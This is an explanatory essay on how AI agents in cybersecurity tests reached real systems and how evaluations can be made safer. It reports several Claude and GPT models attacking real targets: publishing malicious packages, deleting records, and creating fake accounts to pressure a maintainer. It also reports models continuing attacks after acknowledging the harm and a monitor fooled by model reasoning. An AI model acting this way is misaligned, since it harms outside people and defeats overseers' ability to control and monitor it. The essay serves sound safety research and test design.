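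This difference is large, but it doesn't prove that the belief caused the behaviour. The model sorted the runs itself, and whatever led it to call one run a test may also have made it more cautious. To establish the cause, researchers have to change the belief while keeping everything else the same.

In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed* (2025), Hua, Qin and colleagues trained a model to add a harmless kind of annotation to its code when it thought it was being tested. They then altered its internal activations to suppress its awareness of the test, and the model behaved as it did in deployment, even when the prompt contained a clear sign of a test. This shows that the technique can work on a habit that researchers trained into a model. A habit that arises during ordinary training may be harder to suppress, and the result would be harder to check.

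### Tests that reached real targets

In *An Alignment Assessment of Recent Cybersecurity Incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic describes four cases from tests in which its Claude models had to find a hidden piece of data on a fictional organisation's systems. The prompts told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the test environment connected.

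Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for its fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records. An internal research model broke into other organisations' systems but stopped when it realised they were real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried eight times to give up, but a fault in the test software kept the session going. The model eventually broke into an outside system.

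Anthropic found the first three incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts, but that search missed some transcripts of runs with internet access, including the ones from the fourth incident. A later search of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as serious. Anthropic at first blamed the incidents mainly on the faulty set-up, because the models kept describing the internet as simulated. It now says it shouldn't have drawn such strong conclusions from the models' stated beliefs.

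An incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, had a different cause. AISI's *Incident Report* (August 2026) explains that its testers had deliberately allowed internet access, partly so that agents could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. They ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models, and in ten runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. Nine of those ten were among the 43 runs with Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), and the other involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

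In the most serious run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to an open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. The unsanctioned actions began on 25 July, but AISI did not discover them until 28 July, when its general security monitoring detected unusual traffic. Staff then stopped every run within about an hour.

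Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, called the attacks "entirely unsurprising" given the open internet access and disabled filters. AISI accepts that its design partly enabled them. Some prompts also contained an error that made the task appear impossible within the rules, but Mythos 5 acted this way even in some runs where it had the instructions it needed. The permissive set-up let the agent reach a stranger's project, but it doesn't explain why the agent attacked one.

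Isolation can fail too. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) notes that OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment.

Another OpenAI incident affected Services Australia, a government agency, and led Australia's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet to review the government's response. The department's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* found that OpenAI had notified the agency too late and inadequately, and recommended that the government consider mandatory deadlines for reporting AI incidents. Its executive summary is better evidence about reporting than about test design, for which it is weak evidence because it doesn't establish whether the incident arose during a test.

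### Replaying the incidents

Replays let researchers change the information an agent has at a critical moment and see whether it acts differently. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes AISI's replays of the attack on the open-source project. During a long task, a model periodically condenses its work into a summary and continues from there. The researchers took the summary Mythos 5 had when it was about to submit the malicious code and added between 0 and 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise and that the agent was on the real internet. They tested nine different numbers of statements, with 25 replays of each. Another program supplied imitation responses so that nobody outside could be harmed.

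They also paused the model to ask it about the situation. With about four added statements, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside its task. But the attack rate didn't fall when it resumed the task. It continued the attack in all 25 replays with 16 added statements, which puts the true rate under those conditions above about 89%.

An explicit order worked much better. When the researchers added a section telling the model not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 replays. That rate would still be unacceptable in an agent with access to real systems. The same order from a user might have worked better still, since this one was in the model's own summary, where instructions don't normally appear.

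Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in situations where, when asked, they answered that the attack would harm real people. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, never continued the attack. The size of this gap between answers and actions depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a gap in just three models (Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5).

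Anthropic's replays of its Mythos 5 incident gave a similar result. Just before the model committed to publishing the malicious package, the researchers gave it stronger evidence that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still took actions outside the test environment in about 45% of replays. Only an unambiguous statement that it had reached a live host on the public internet stopped it from publishing the package by its original route. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to publish it in 22% of replays.

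Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each piece of output from the incident without the surrounding task. The copies judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system, but during the incident the model had clearly identified only about 1% as real. A tester who measured only the ability to recognise a real system would therefore have badly overestimated how well the model would use that ability during a long task.

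Opus 4.7, by contrast, usually accepted that the company was real but believed it had permission to attack. It acted against the company in about 69% of unmodified replays and 67% of those with extra evidence that the company was real. A notice on the company's system forbidding access cut the figure to 23%, and most of the remaining actions only viewed or read data. A firm message from the operator cut it to zero. Tests should therefore vary permission and realism separately.

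The timing of an instruction also matters. When Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 that only the named systems were in scope, the model stopped immediately in 90% of replays. When it took three more turns between the reminder and the critical moment, it stopped in only 40%. A short test that ends soon after the instruction would make the model look much more obedient than it is over a long task.

### Fewer attacks or more suspicion

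Järviniemi and colleagues also built 100 simulated cybersecurity scenarios to see whether the incident was a one-off. They measured how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. Anthropic built its own simulation and counted any severely harmful action, including faking an identity. Both tests used an automated program to simulate the rest of the world.

| Model | Järviniemi and colleagues: tried to deliver malicious code | Anthropic: any severely harmful action |
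|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | 82% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | 31% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | 33% |

Mythos 5 was the worst of these models in both tests, but the other rates differ so much that neither column can be used to forecast real use. The rates differ partly because the teams counted different things. Anthropic also warns that its program tried to provoke misbehaviour, and that in every severely harmful run the model had described some part of the situation as fake, which was correct in these tests but not in the incidents.

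Evaluation awareness can make such rates too low, but a model that suspects its targets are fake may attack more freely than it would in reality, which can make them too high. Järviniemi and colleagues call this suspicion *simulation awareness* and measure it separately.

In the researchers' scenarios, Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test (a test of whether it respects its intended limits) in only 2% of runs. When the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified an alignment test 45% of the time. The 2% comes from 100 runs, so the true rate could be as high as 7%. The question may also have made the model suspect a test when it hadn't before, so the 45% measures what it can work out when asked rather than what it was thinking during the run.

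The newer Claude models attacked far less often but showed much more awareness of the test, so Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better behaviour and how much from recognising the test. A low attack rate can also mislead for simpler reasons. GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code, but when it gave up, it mainly cited practical obstacles in its reasoning rather than harm or the rules. It might have gone further if the attack had been easier.

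### Safer test environments

AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after the incident. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026), published on 1 October, announced that AISI had made the three changes it had promised and could resume most of its testing. It now controls internet access more tightly and monitors tests while they run, and it has reassessed how it designs them. The *Incident Report* had said that testers should have to justify internet access each time, not grant it by default, and should check that an agent can solve the task by the intended route. AISI (2026) also wants test environments to prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

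Live monitoring can fail when the monitor relies on the model's written reasoning. When Anthropic ran one of its existing monitors on the Mythos 5 incident, it flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated and the activity as permitted. Without that reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. A monitor for a test should therefore also judge the actions alone, using the tester's own list of permitted targets. Anthropic reports that newer monitors, which can block actions as they happen, catch this behaviour reliably.

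On 12 November 2026, Australia's government published *Securing AI testing environments*, guidance for tests where agents have access to code, tools, credentials or networks, or where testers have weakened the model's safeguards. It advises testers to:

- work out beforehand how an agent could misuse its tools, permissions and network access;
- give it as few permissions as possible, with credentials that expire quickly and that staff can revoke;
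- rehearse an emergency shutdown;
- avoid relying only on prompts or the model's own safeguards.

The payment agent could use a password that expires after an hour and works only with the imitation bank, so that it fails if someone accidentally connects the agent to the real one. Staff should also time how long it takes to shut the agent down. If the agent can send four payments a minute and staff take six minutes to stop it, up to 24 more payments could go out after someone notices the problem. Staff may also find during a rehearsal that the stop button closes the tester's screen but leaves the agent running.

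An agent should be able to end the session when it reports that a task is impossible, and the Opus 4.6 incident suggests testing this too. Testers should keep some impossible tasks, because real work includes them, but they should know which tasks are impossible and count a clear report of the problem as a pass.

### What isolation costs

A complete simulation is the safest option, but a capable model may recognize it as a simulation. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes a pre-release test in which another program simulated everything outside the model, so the model couldn't affect anyone. Järviniemi and colleagues report that GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code in 32% of the simulated runs, but in 89% it wrote in its reasoning that the results of its tool calls were fabricated. The attack rate in reality might be lower, because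 the model would have taken the harm seriously, or higher, if it suspected a test and held back in some runs.

Järviniemi and colleagues recommend counting bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model says it is in a simulation. Models have been wrong about this in real incidents, and Astra's attacks were outside the scope of its task whether the targets were real or not. A critic could fairly object to using the 32% as a forecast, because harming an imaginary person isn't the same as harming a real one. The attacks are still a warning, because an agent that ignores its limits whenever it thinks nothing is real becomes dangerous as soon as it is mistaken.

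There are options between a complete simulation and open access:

| Set-up | Harm that remains possible | What may give the test away |
|---|---|---|
| A language model imitates every tool | Very little, if the isolation holds | Replies that contradict one another |
| Private copies of real software | Escape through a connection that nobody noticed | Empty accounts and old data |
| Real websites to read, private copies to change | Requests that leak data or overload a site | Changes that never appear on the public site |
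| Live services with narrow permissions | Anything that the permissions allow | Unusually tight limits |

Private copies of real software seem the best choice for most dangerous tests. They behave like the originals because they run the same code, and testers can load the tools an agent needs beforehand instead of letting it download them. A hospital's record system is easier to copy than the whole internet, so an isolated test loses less realism when the agent has a narrow job. It loses the most when the agent must search widely and deal with strangers.

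How much containment weakens a test also depends on the test's purpose. A tester who wants to know whether an agent can break into a system can use a copy and tell the agent so, because believing the system is fake doesn't reduce the agent's skill, though it may reduce its effort. Testing whether the agent would attack without permission requires it to treat the target as real. Giving it open internet access to make the target convincing would expose outsiders to the behaviour being tested.

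### Matched tests that could settle the question

Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action in 21% of its runs in AISI's live test and tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of the simulated scenarios. The gap doesn't show how much simulation changes the rate, because the tasks were different and the researchers counted different actions. The live rate is also imprecise, with a 95% interval of about 11% to 35% from only 43 runs.

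A fair comparison of live and simulated tests would use the same task and measure in both. Testers could set up a small company and a software project on the real internet, staffed by people who have agreed to take part. A gateway would let the agent act only on those systems. Other agents of the same version would be given an exact copy in an isolated simulation. If an agent attacked the company, the testers would be the victims, even though the system was live.

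The testers could then run the live and simulated environments in two versions each, one ordinary and one with obvious signs of a test, such as invented-looking names. Comparing the two ordinary versions would measure the effect of simulation. Comparing the two versions within one environment would measure how signs of a test change behaviour, even if the agent never mentions them. The testers should also ask some agents about the situation, but only in separate copies of the run, so the question can't influence the behaviour they are measuring.

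Testers would need about 290 runs in each of two environments to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between attack rates of 20% and 30%. Anthropic's incident runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours, so even at 10 hours per run, this comparison would take nearly 6,000 hours of agent time. Telling a 1% rate from a 2% rate would take about 2,300 runs in each environment.

If attack rates in simulation matched those on live systems for several agents and kinds of task, developers could rely on isolated tests for similar behaviour and avoid most live tests. If simulation consistently produced more attacks, its results would still be useful as a cautious estimate. Fewer attacks in simulation would be worrying, because an agent could then pass every isolated test and still be dangerous in use.

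Testers can compare how an agent behaves in simulated and real situations only when they or consenting volunteers can accept the harm. A company can let an agent steal money from it, and a hospital can let an agent order unnecessary blood tests for volunteers. Neither test would show whether believing a patient is real changes how the agent handles an order that would kill the patient.
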